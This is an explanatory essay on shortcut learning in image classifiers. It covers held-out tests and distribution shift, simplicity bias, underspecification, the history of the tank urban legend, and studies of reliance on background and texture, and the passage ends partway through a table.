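# Shortcut learning in image classifiers: can tests reveal it, or only explanation?

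## What is a shortcut, and why can a high test score hide one?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "cow", "pneumonia" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from thousands or millions of labelled examples. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until it produces the right labels, and nobody writes down the rule the network follows. If nearly every cow in the examples stands on grass, the network can score well by detecting grass, and it will then miss a cow on a beach. Researchers call this kind of rule a shortcut, meaning one that works on data like the training data but fails when an incidental cue changes.

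Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, brought together under this name a number of failures that others had discussed separately: as dataset bias, as the "Clever Hans effect" (after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its audience), and as the tank legend, an old story about an army network that learned the weather instead of tanks. They also argue that the phenomenon is not peculiar to machines. In one experiment rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, which was surprising, since rats have very crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability vanished. (The anecdote rests on a personal communication, so it is an illustration more than evidence.)

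### Training, held-out tests and distribution shift

During training, a network whose internal numbers start out random labels a batch of pictures. A formula called the loss function measures how far those labels are from the correct ones. An optimiser, usually some version of stochastic gradient descent, then changes every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and the process repeats with another batch. The only signal is how close the labels on these pictures came to the correct ones, and nothing in the process defines what a cow is.

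A network with millions of adjustable numbers can memorise its training pictures, so a good score on them proves little. Developers therefore usually run a held-out test. They split the collection at random, train the network on one part, and then count how often it labels the other part correctly. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same source and share the same regularities. Statisticians call such samples "independent and identically distributed", so the held-out test is also called an i.i.d. test. It is good at catching memorisation, and its score predicts roughly how well the network will do on further pictures from the same source.

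Once in use, a classifier often receives pictures from a different source than its training data. A systematic difference between the two is called a distribution shift. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) separates two forms. Labels can become more or less common, as when a herd grows, or pictures with the same label can start to look different, as when the herd moves to the coast. Shortcuts do most of their harm under the second form.

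### Four nested groups of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort the decision rules a network might learn into four groups, each inside the one before, to show where shortcuts fit. They use the toy task of telling pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

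The outermost group contains every possible rule, including useless ones. "Answer 'star' whenever there is a white pixel" belongs only to this group, because the moon pictures have white pixels too. The next group contains the rules that give the right answers on the training pictures. Some of these fit accidents of the particular examples and fail on held-out pictures, which is called overfitting. The third group contains the rules that also pass the held-out test. For stars and moons there are at least three: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. The intended solution is at the centre. It keeps working on pictures that differ systematically from the training data, and here it is to go by shape. A shortcut is any rule that passes the held-out test but is not the intended solution.

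Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain three-layer network on the toy pictures, and it easily labelled new pictures of the same kind. When they moved the stars and moons to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had been classifying the pictures by the location of the shapes. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

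People decide that shape is the right feature to classify by, with some use of the classifier in mind, and nothing in the training pictures marks it as right. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Perhaps for this reason, formal definitions of a shortcut vary. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified definition.

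### A cue in the data and a cue in use

A classifier fails in this way only if the data offers a cue and the network uses it. Geirhos and colleagues call the cue a shortcut opportunity, meaning an incidental feature of the dataset that would suffice to predict the label, whether or not any network uses it. Reliance is the network's actual use of a cue. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is about choosing the best algorithm for a given problem rather than classifying images, makes this distinction formally. A feature is spurious if, during training, it carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, but carries no such information in deployment. Shortcut learning means that the predictor relies on the spurious feature.

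Shortcut opportunities and reliance on them require different checks. Anyone can look for opportunities by going through the pictures, without running a network. To show that a network relies on a cue, someone has to change the cue and see whether the output changes. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes such a check for robots that follow instructions in words. In training, task A comes with one visual cue and task B with another. The test swaps the cues and counts how often the robot attempts the task that goes with the cue instead of the one in the instruction.

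Classifiers can also rely on a shortcut to different degrees, and an average score can hide the difference. In an experiment on text, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports that a classifier with standard training was right 87.0% of the time when an incidental cue agreed with the label, 75.9% on clean examples and 57.4% when the cue contradicted the label. A second classifier, trained to rely less on such cues, scored 72.6%, 71.6% and 67.1%. The second classifier's accuracy varied less across the three conditions, but the first has the higher unweighted average, 73.4% to 70.4%.

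### Why the held-out test misses it

If two rules give the same label to every picture a source produces, they will get the same held-out score, however large the test is. The location rule and the shape rule for stars and moons are such a pair. They give different labels only to pictures the source does not produce, and a random split of the collection contains none of those.

When a shortcut and the intended rule occasionally disagree, the shortcut can score higher on the held-out test. Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, and the two are equally common. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels mostly on sand, so the background matches the label in 95% of the pictures. A rule based on the animal's shape is right in 92%, because some animals are half hidden or at odd angles. A developer who picks the rule with the better score therefore picks the shortcut. Collecting more test pictures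 from the same source does not help. With 10,000 pictures, the sampling error on each score is only about a quarter of a point, so the three-point lead is real. The test accurately measures performance on that source, but the source is the problem because its backgrounds usually match the labels.

Now suppose the background is unrelated to the animal, and a share *g* of the new pictures shows grass. The background rule answers "cow" on all of these and is right on half, which adds *g*/2 to its accuracy. It answers "camel" on the rest and is right on half of those, which adds (1 − *g*)/2. Its accuracy is therefore one half, whatever the value of *g*. The shape rule ignores the background, so its accuracy doesn't change.

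| Rule | Same source as training | Background independent of label | Background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Shape | 92% | 92% | 92% |

In this example, combining both cues is no more accurate than using the background alone. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, they give different answers on 12.2% of the pictures, and the background rule is right in 62% of those cases. The best held-out score therefore comes from always following the background and ignoring the shape.

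The 95% figure is a convenient choice, but researchers have used the same strength in datasets for studying shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes two sets of handwritten digits in which an incidental cue, colour in one and a patch in the other, predicts the label in 95% of cases.

### Why training tends to settle on easy cues

So far, the network has learned the background rule because it scores better. Networks also take shortcuts when they could learn another rule that is just as good or better.

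Classifiers learn shortcuts partly because of how they are trained. Geirhos and colleagues point out that discriminative learning, which trains a model to separate labels, can use any feature that separates them in the data at hand. The classifier doesn't have to learn what a whole cow looks like. Cross-entropy, the most common loss function for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and some networks have ended up with rules that depend on a single pixel.

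The other part is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules before complicated ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested it on artificial data in which they knew the best accuracy each cue allowed. They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach that accuracy. One cue needed a single straight cut and allowed at most 95%. For each of the others, the two classes lay in seven alternating bands, so the boundary needed six pieces, but it could reach 100%. Small networks trained on all the cues together scored about 95% on held-out data. When the experimenters scrambled the simple cue so that it no longer had any connection with the label, accuracy fell to about 50%. When they instead removed the simple cue from the training data, the same networks learned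 the other cues and scored 100%. This is close to the cows and camels example, except that here the networks relied on the shortcut even though it lowered their score on the ordinary held-out test by five points.

Shah and colleagues found the same thing with pictures. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, a zero with a car and a one with a truck, and trained four standard image networks to tell the pairs apart. All four went by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although GoogLeNet could tell the vehicles apart 95.4% of the time when it had only the photographs. The networks' confidence didn't reveal this either, because it stayed high even when several of the complex cues contradicted the simple one.

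*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. Hermann and colleagues generated images containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that hinted at the label, and varied the shapes' sizes. A standard image network relied on the larger circle even when the smaller square was the better guide. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, so size alone may partly explain why classifiers rely on them. Because some use of the weaker cue can be statistically correct, Hermann and colleagues also compare a model's reliance on the cues with that of the best possible classifier for the data. By this measure, purely linear models showed little bias towards the more available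 cue, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce one, and additional layers made it larger.

These experiments call for some caution. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that earlier demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias use semi-synthetic datasets, because it is easier to define a "feature" in them. The word "simple" also has several competing meanings in the literature. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) collects several, including low-frequency patterns and features that a linear readout can recover before any training. The digit-and-truck result shows how far the bias can go, but not how far it goes with ordinary photographs.

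A natural remedy is more data, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when that works. They treat training as compression. The cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to write the rule down, plus, for each training picture, the bits needed to record the correct label given what the rule predicts:

total cost = bits for the rule + *N* × bits per picture

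With few pictures, the first term dominates and favours a crude rule, but accuracy counts for more as *N* grows. In the cow example, the background rule needs about 0.29 bits per picture. A shape rule that was right 99% of the time would need about 0.08 bits per picture. If it took 1,000 more bits to write down, its total would fall below the background rule's at roughly 4,900 pictures. But the shape rule in the example is right only 92% of the time and needs 0.40 bits per picture, so its total will stay higher however many pictures are added from the same source. More varied pictures might change this, because they weaken the background cue. Marty and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the amount of data, past which more data favours learning elaborate cues that are just as unreliable. They report that networks followed the predicted sequence on a modified set of coloured digits, another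 semi-synthetic test.

### Equal scores, different networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that two copies of a network trained on the same data with the same procedure often go wrong in different ways. This suggests that the data and procedure don't always push a network towards a particular shortcut. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data.

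Their simplest example uses an epidemic model rather than a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10, and also when β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Both pairs of values fit the early case counts equally well, but in the standard model the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%.

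D'Amour and colleagues trained one network design, ResNet-50, fifty times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. On photographs held out from training, the fifty networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The team then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular requirement. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A network's held-out score did not predict how well it did on the pixelated versions. Overall scores varied much less on another test, ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. But pairs of networks gave different answers on 51% of its pictures, compared with 25% for ImageNet photographs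 of the same kinds of object.

Distribution shift ordinarily lowers the average score. The new finding is the spread between copies of the same network, which appeared in systems closer to practical use. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from their training than on the standard test, although that comparison rests on only 287 images from the new camera. The clearest evidence about shortcuts comes from language. D'Amour and colleagues trained a hundred copies of a system that judges how similar two sentences are, and measured how closely its associations between professions and gender tracked American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies, while the main test score stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. How much a copy relied on the stereotype depended largely on the random seed. A stress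 test result therefore applies only to the trained network that was tested, and a developer who retrains the same design has to test again.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best held-out score requires the shortcut. Classifying cows and camels is a structural case, because ignoring the background lowers the score by three points. When the pipeline is underspecified, a network without the shortcut may score just as well, and developers need to add a requirement that selects that network. In a preliminary experiment on predicting kidney injury from hospital records, a model trained without the time stamps matched the original's held-out performance.

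They advise building stress tests around each application, but admit that this is hard, since success on one stress test is often weak evidence of success on another. Somebody also has to think of a cue before testing for it, and *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) adds that networks may use features that people cannot notice. These problems can lead to a much stronger claim, that only explanation can reveal a shortcut. On this view, no set of scores will expose a cue that nobody suspected, so one has to find out how the network arrives at its answers. Explanations are mainly of two kinds. A heatmap is a picture that scores each part of an input by its supposed importance to the output. A mechanistic explanation describes the internal components that produce a behaviour, and researchers check it by altering those components.

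## Did an army network really learn the weather instead of tanks?

People who worry that nobody can tell what a network has learned often tell a story about tanks. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence, and his brother Stuart printed the best-known version in a 1992 article, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). In their version, set in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network from the late 1950s, the army wanted a network that could recognise tanks partly hidden among trees. Researchers photographed a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. The trained network told the two sets apart, even on photographs the researchers had kept out of training. But when they took more photographs in the same wood, the network could not tell which ones had tanks. Somebody eventually noticed that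 the original photographs without tanks came from a cloudy day and those with tanks from a sunny one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

Told this way, the story is a clear example of a shortcut. The Dreyfus brothers used it to argue that a network will share our sense of which things belong together only if it also shares the size, structure, starting connections and socialisation of a human brain. But they introduced the episode as a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage almost word for word in a book published the same year, but, as Kaufman noticed, he left out the word "legend". Neither text gives a source.

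### Twenty versions and no original

The essayist Gwern Branwen spent years looking for the original story and collected about twenty versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Besides the Dreyfus article, they include a web page by Neil Fraser, a lecture at Rice University, a statistics book by Gordon Rugg and a beginner's guide to AI by Blay Whitby. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, told another version in *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, a Web of Stories video recorded in 2011.

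| Version | When it happened | What the network had to tell apart | What it used instead | How the failure came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus brothers, 1992 | Early perceptron days | Woods with and without tanks | Sun with tanks, cloud without | More photographs of the same wood |
| Fraser, 1998 | 1980s | Trees with and without hidden tanks | Cloud with tanks, sun without | New photographs ordered by the Pentagon |
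| Rice lecture, 2002 | Gulf War | Friendly and enemy tanks | Clean publicity shots against blurred spy photographs | Robot tanks shot at everything or nothing |
| Rugg, 2007 | Not given | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Sunny Arizona against the grey steppe | A demonstration for the military |
| Minsky, 2011 | Not given | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Two rolls of film, developed differently | The researchers found out within hours |
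| Whitby, 2012 | Not given | A firing range with and without tanks | Angle of the shadows, morning or afternoon | A "tank" answer when the tank was out of sight |

Fraser says there were 200 photographs, half of them set aside for testing, while the Dreyfus brothers give no number. *The Future of Neural Networks* (2012) follows Fraser's plot closely, including the Pentagon's wish to make its tanks harder to attack, but has the tanks photographed in sunshine. It also presents the story as fact, although Fraser had said that it might be apocryphal. One person told Branwen that he heard the story in 1984, with pigeons instead of a network.

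The versions also describe different mistakes. In a few, the network fails on the first photographs from outside the training set, which could be ordinary overfitting. A shortcut is clearly involved only in the versions where the network passes a held-out test and then fails on newly collected photographs.

Contradictions alone do not prove that nothing happened, since people garble true events too. Branwen puts more weight on the lack of an original source. Searching for the origin of a true popular anecdote usually turns up some obscure account that differs from the retellings but is recognisably the same event. Here the citations lead back only to the Dreyfus brothers or to somebody's memory of a lecture. Kaufman adds that the story lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts, which is a good reason to distrust it.

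### Fredkin's question and Philco's tanks

Kaufman also found it suspicious that nobody involved had come forward, but Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who had founded an imaging company in Los Angeles, had done so in February 2013. Fredkin told Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had often retold the story, in an email that it came from Fredkin himself. About half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker showed how to train a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin objected that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

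In the email, which Branwen reproduces, Fredkin doesn't claim that anyone checked his objection. Branwen infers that nobody ever confirmed it, since Fredkin knew the small field well and would probably have heard. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on one man's recollection after fifty years.

The objection was reasonable for its time. A perceptron multiplies each light reading from the picture by a weight, adds up the results and answers "tank" if the total passes a threshold. If all the weights are equal, the total depends only on the amount of light in the picture, so a rule based on brightness is one of the easiest for a perceptron to find.

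Branwen thinks the speaker was describing work at Philco, an electronics company, which is well documented. *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) describes how two Philco engineers used a two-level classifier to detect complex targets in aerial photographs. Units in the lower level examined small areas of the image, and the upper level combined their decisions. Laveen Kanal recalled the project in a 1991 foreword. His team had set the weights by statistical methods instead of training the network step by step. The method recognised tanks well enough that the Army agency funding the work made the final reports secret, so the team could not publish them. The funding then went to a rival group working on optical filters.

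Neither Kanal nor the 1964 paper mentions a failure. But Kanal was describing his own project, and a network that had learned a shortcut would also have succeeded on the project's own photographs. Branwen notes that the record contains no sign of a field trial or later testing that could have exposed a shortcut.

The stronger evidence against the story is that the engineers removed absolute brightness from the photographs before classifying them. Harley, Bryan and colleagues (1962), in an earlier Philco report that Kanal co-wrote, explain that the Laplacian operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale". The Laplacian replaces each pixel with a measure of how much it differs from its neighbours. A common form multiplies the pixel's brightness by four and subtracts the brightness of the pixels above, below, left and right. A pixel of brightness 120 whose four neighbours are all at 100 gives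 480 − 400 = 80. If every pixel becomes 30 units brighter, the result is 600 − 520, which is still 80. A uniform patch gives zero whether it is bright or dim, so a classifier that receives only these values cannot measure the total light in the scene.

This protection is incomplete because stronger sunlight tends to multiply brightness instead of adding to it. If every pixel in the example becomes 50% brighter, the result rises from 80 to 120. Some trace of the weather could survive, depending on how the engineers turned these values into black and white, a step Branwen finds hard to follow in the 1964 paper. Shadows also have edges, which the Laplacian preserves. The preprocessing therefore answers Fredkin's objection about bright and dim pictures better than the Dreyfus version, where the cue is shadows. On shadows, Branwen can say only that the photographs seem to have been taken from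 low altitude and in similar, possibly controlled, lighting.

The rest of the history is Branwen's reconstruction. He supposes that Fredkin heard the Philco talk and that the speaker could not answer him on the spot. In his account, listeners repeated the objection, and people eventually began to describe the possible flaw as a real one. Secrecy and the loss of funding kept the engineers from correcting the rumour. The story didn't explain how the flaw was discovered, so each teller added an explanation, until Dreyfus published a version. The reconstruction is coherent, but there is no documentary evidence that Fredkin and the Philco engineers were ever in the same room. Fredkin's phrase "random net" is also an awkward description of a system whose designers calculated its weights.

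Branwen considers other Army projects unlikely, partly because their reports should have surfaced after half a century, but some have surfaced. In *Undercover Algorithm* (2022), O'Connor, a former imagery analyst, describes how the CIA's photographic interpretation centre funded perceptron research from 1963 to 1966. He quotes a 1966 contract document that lists several other target recognisers, including two for the Army and one that Stanford built for Fort Monmouth, an Army base. The list omits most of the makers, so Philco's machine may be one of them. A report that the CIA has since released, *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, includes "Tanks-Versus-Background Experiments" and an adaptive learning program, which sounds closer to what Fredkin remembered.

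So Fredkin may have been listening to someone else. But none of these records describes a network that learned the weather. The officials O'Connor quotes had other complaints. In 1963 they wrote that such systems needed every image at a standard scale and orientation, and in 1966 that all of them had serious deficiencies for operational use. Engineers elsewhere were discarding brightness too. A report from SRI, the Stanford institute, has a section on removing the grey scale from aerial photographs and generating solid outlines.

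### What the story would show if it were true

Fraser took the story as proof that nobody can analyse a trained network with more than a few dozen neurons. A computer architecture textbook by Null and Lobur repeats the story and puts the limit at ten to twenty. The story doesn't support this conclusion very well. In most versions, new photographs expose the failure, and a person finds the cause by looking through the old ones, without analysing the network. Taken at face value, the story supports testing on new photographs and looking carefully at the data.

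The story is a weaker argument for testing than it seems, because new photographs reveal the shortcut only if they break the link between the weather and the tanks. Suppose the researchers in the Dreyfus version returned to the wood twice, once with tanks and once without, and had an even chance of sun each time. One time in four, the weather would match the original pattern, the network would score perfectly again, and the test would miss the shortcut. One time in four, the pattern would reverse and every answer would be wrong. The other half of the time, both visits would have the same weather, and the network would give the same answer to every picture.

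The diagnosis is also incomplete. Noticing that the tanks came with sunshine shows only that the network could have used sunshine as a shortcut, and in most versions nobody darkens a tank photograph to see whether the answer changes. Whitby's version comes closest to such a test, since its network outputs "tank" when the tank is completely hidden behind a dune.

Minsky told his version of the tank story after an anecdote about something he had witnessed. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to distinguish scores of Bach chorales from chorales by conservatory students. While visiting, Minsky looked through the pages and saw that in one bottom corner, one set had a single whole note where the other usually had four quarter notes. The friend went back to the data and told him that he had guessed right. No test had failed, and Minsky found the cue by reading the input. This worked because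 the cue was visible and he knew what sheet music normally looks like. His account of the tanks is much vaguer, and he says only that the events happened at "one of our research institutions".

Fredkin, too, got his idea from looking at the pictures. If Branwen's reconstruction is right, the failed test was made up later to finish the story, so the story gives no evidence about whether tests catch shortcuts that nobody suspects.

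### Parable or real examples

Branwen wants people to stop telling the story. He argues that a myth cannot show how common or how serious the problem is, and that researchers who build diagnostic tools need real cases to test them on. He also thinks the story encourages complacency by suggesting that neural networks are toys whose failures are obvious and funny.

Branwen also doubts that a modern network would fail in this way. Developers often normalise image brightness and train on randomly brightened or darkened copies. They also commonly start from a network that has already learned edges and shapes from a million varied photographs. For cues other than brightness, he cites a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a car classifier trained on one photograph collection fell from 57% to 36% when tested on another. He finds this encouraging because the classifier still worked to some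 extent. But a 21-point drop would matter a great deal to anyone relying on the classifier, which was also not a neural network.

He also claims that such errors correct themselves because each mistake supplies a new training example, but this is true only where somebody notices the mistakes and labels them.

Most people who retell the story know that it is doubtful. Fraser wrote that its truth "doesn't really matter" because it illustrates the problem so well. Yudkowsky calls it a parable that may or may not be fact, and David Gerhard, in a technical report on detecting musical pitch, says that it is probably apocryphal but describes a true difficulty. An invented example can indeed explain a mechanism, as cows on grass do, but the qualifications get lost in retelling, as they did between the two Dreyfus texts of 1992. Similarly, a blog post described a badly trained classifier of wolves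 and huskies as an accident, although its makers had trained it badly on purpose.

Real examples are easy to find. Branwen lists a fish-identification competition in which a network learned to classify the original photographs almost at once, then failed on the organisers' validation set because it had used the boat in the picture to identify the species. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained anti-tank dogs on Soviet tanks, so in battle the dogs sought those out instead of German ones, apparently going by the smell of the fuel.

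Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, describes a case in which an explanation did find the cause. His students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, and they differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate until a heatmap showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich called this the oldest mistake in the book, "even if it was apocryphal", so he evidently knew the tank story but made the mistake anyway. He concluded that photographs should be taken in random order even when nobody knows what the randomisation is meant to control for. If tanks and empty woods had been photographed in random order over many days, neither the weather nor the film could have indicated which photographs contained tanks.

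## Do photo classifiers recognise the object or its background and texture?

The backgrounds of ordinary photographs are not randomised, and classifiers can miss cows on beaches. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) submitted a few cow photographs to a commercial recognition service. For cows in an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For one photograph taken by the sea, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow".

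A few chosen pictures show only that such failures happen. To find out how often, Beery and colleagues used photographs that nobody had composed.

### Wildlife cameras in new places

Biologists fix a camera trap in one spot, and it takes a picture when it detects heat or movement. The background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer frames the animal. Beery and colleagues picked 20 camera locations at random from a collection of 140, all in the American Southwest so that the same animals appeared throughout. The 57,868 pictures showed 15 kinds of animal, such as coyotes and bobcats, or no animal.

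They trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the locations and tested it there and at nine others. At the ten familiar locations, the training pictures came from even-numbered days and the test pictures from odd-numbered days, which is close to an ordinary held-out test. The nine new locations served as an external test, one on data collected elsewhere. Excluding empty pictures, the classifier mislabelled 19.1% of the pictures at familiar locations and 41.0% at new ones.

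The mix of species was similar at the familiar and new locations, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. When Beery and colleagues cropped every picture to a box around the animal and trained again, the error rate fell to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones, so the gap shrank from 22 points to 11. That suggests the surroundings caused many of the extra errors, although cropping also enlarges small animals and makes every picture easier. The remaining gap may come from background inside the box, or from the different lighting, viewing angles and sometimes camera types at new locations. The experimenters never moved an animal from one background to another, so their results make the background a likely cause but don't isolate its effect.

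More pictures from the same cameras barely improved accuracy at new locations, which was 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimate that a classifier needs 10,000 examples of an animal to reach the error rate at new locations that it reaches at familiar ones with 500. The estimate is rough because the lines they fitted explain only about a quarter of the variation.

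Performance fell less at new locations for finding animals than for naming them. A detector, a network that draws a box around each animal, did only a little worse at new locations. When it could use the clearest frame in each burst of pictures, it did about equally well at familiar and new locations. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) use a general detector to find the animals, then train a classifier to name them from a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. They blame failures in new regions on unfamiliar species as well as backgrounds. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the 2018 pictures with photographs from the Serengeti to test how classifiers cope with a change of region.

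### Putting the object on another background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, kept the object and changed the background, which the camera-trap study had not done. Earlier researchers had found that AlexNet, an older network, could label some pictures correctly from the background alone. Xiao and colleagues wanted to know how much newer networks relied on the background when the object was in plain view.

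"Noise or Signal: The Role of Image Backgrounds in Object Recognition" sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, including dogs, vehicles and insects, with 450 test pictures in each. A program cut the object out of each picture and pasted it onto a background from another picture. In one version, the new background came from the same class, so a dog stayed in a setting typical of dog photos. In a second version it came from a random class, and in a third from the next class on the list.

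The version with the same class is the control, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges that can confuse a network whatever the background. It matters a good deal. Xiao and colleagues tested five networks that had learned from the whole of ImageNet, and the most accurate of them scored as follows:

| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.8% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 85.4% |
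| Object on a background from a random class | 77.6% |

The 19-point drop between the first and last rows overstates reliance on the background. Moving the object to another background of the same class accounts for 11 of those points, and changing the background's class accounts for only about 8. Xiao and colleagues use this smaller difference as their measure of reliance. It ranged from 6 to 14 points for the five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes.

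The backgrounds offered a large shortcut, since networks trained only on backgrounds labelled 40% to 50% of the pictures correctly, where guessing would give 11%. For about 35% of the test pictures, an ordinary network labelled the full picture correctly but gave the wrong label when the object was placed on a random background. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made the network answer with the background's class. The background from a single insect photograph could make the network label up to 52% of the other objects "insect".

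Training on objects with random backgrounds removed most of the reliance on backgrounds. A network trained this way was right only 15% of the time when shown backgrounds alone, and it beat the ordinary network by 17.3 percentage points on pictures with random backgrounds. But it did worse on unaltered pictures, so a developer who looked only at the held-out test would have rejected it, as with the cows and camels.

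It is hard to remove a cue completely. Xiao and colleagues made their background-only pictures by covering the object's bounding box, but the size of the covered area still carried information about the object. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on these pictures. Xiao and colleagues also criticised earlier work for leaving large black rectangles in its test images. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses black, white and patterned noise as backgrounds for its object-only pictures. This is a sensible precaution because a plain filler can itself affect a network.

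### A cat with elephant skin

A shortcut can also lie on the object itself. Several findings conflicted with the view, held by most researchers before 2018, that image networks combined edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Networks could still recognise pictures whose overall shape had been scrambled so that only the texture remained, but they did badly on sketches, which have shape and no texture. Networks called BagNets classify a photograph using only small patches, which they never combine into a larger shape. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet included the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, against 92.9% for a standard ResNet-50. Small surface patterns were therefore a shortcut opportunity, but this result didn't show that ordinary networks used them.

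Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape or by texture. They first turned objects into black silhouettes and edge drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. But a network may fail on such pictures simply because it has never seen any like them. The researchers needed pictures that looked more like photographs and in which shape and texture suggested different objects.

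The researchers made the hybrid images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another and keeps the main contours. From 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, they made 1,280 hybrids in 16 categories, using only objects and textures that all four of their networks labelled correctly. One hybrid has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled the plain photograph of the cat "tabby cat" with 71% confidence and the hybrid "Indian elephant" with 64%.

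People saw each hybrid for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither, which were common because both people and networks found a substantial share of the hybrids hard to recognise.

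To find out whether the preference came from the network's design or its training pictures, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. The accuracy of a BagNet with 9-pixel patches fell from 70.0% to 10.0% when it was trained and tested on these stylised pictures, which confirmed that they had lost most of the local cue. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 81% of its answers to the hybrids, up from 22%. The design was the same, so the training pictures had produced the preference for texture.

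The stylised network also handled almost every distortion tested better than the ordinary network did, except blurring. But on ordinary ImageNet photographs its first guess was right only 60.2% of the time, against 76.1% for the ordinary network. Training on both stylised and ordinary photographs, with a final round on the ordinary ones alone, raised this to 76.7%. A network can therefore benefit from stylised pictures without losing accuracy, provided it also trains on ordinary ones.

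### Taking away one cue at a time

For several years, researchers widely accepted that convolutional networks favour texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, mainly because of how the hybrid images were made. The texture pictures also contained colour and pieces of contour, so a network that answered "elephant" might have been using those instead of texture. Style transfer applied the texture to the background as well as the object, so texture filled more of the picture than shape did. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

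Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt overall shape, and did the same with a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy after each change as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

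| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
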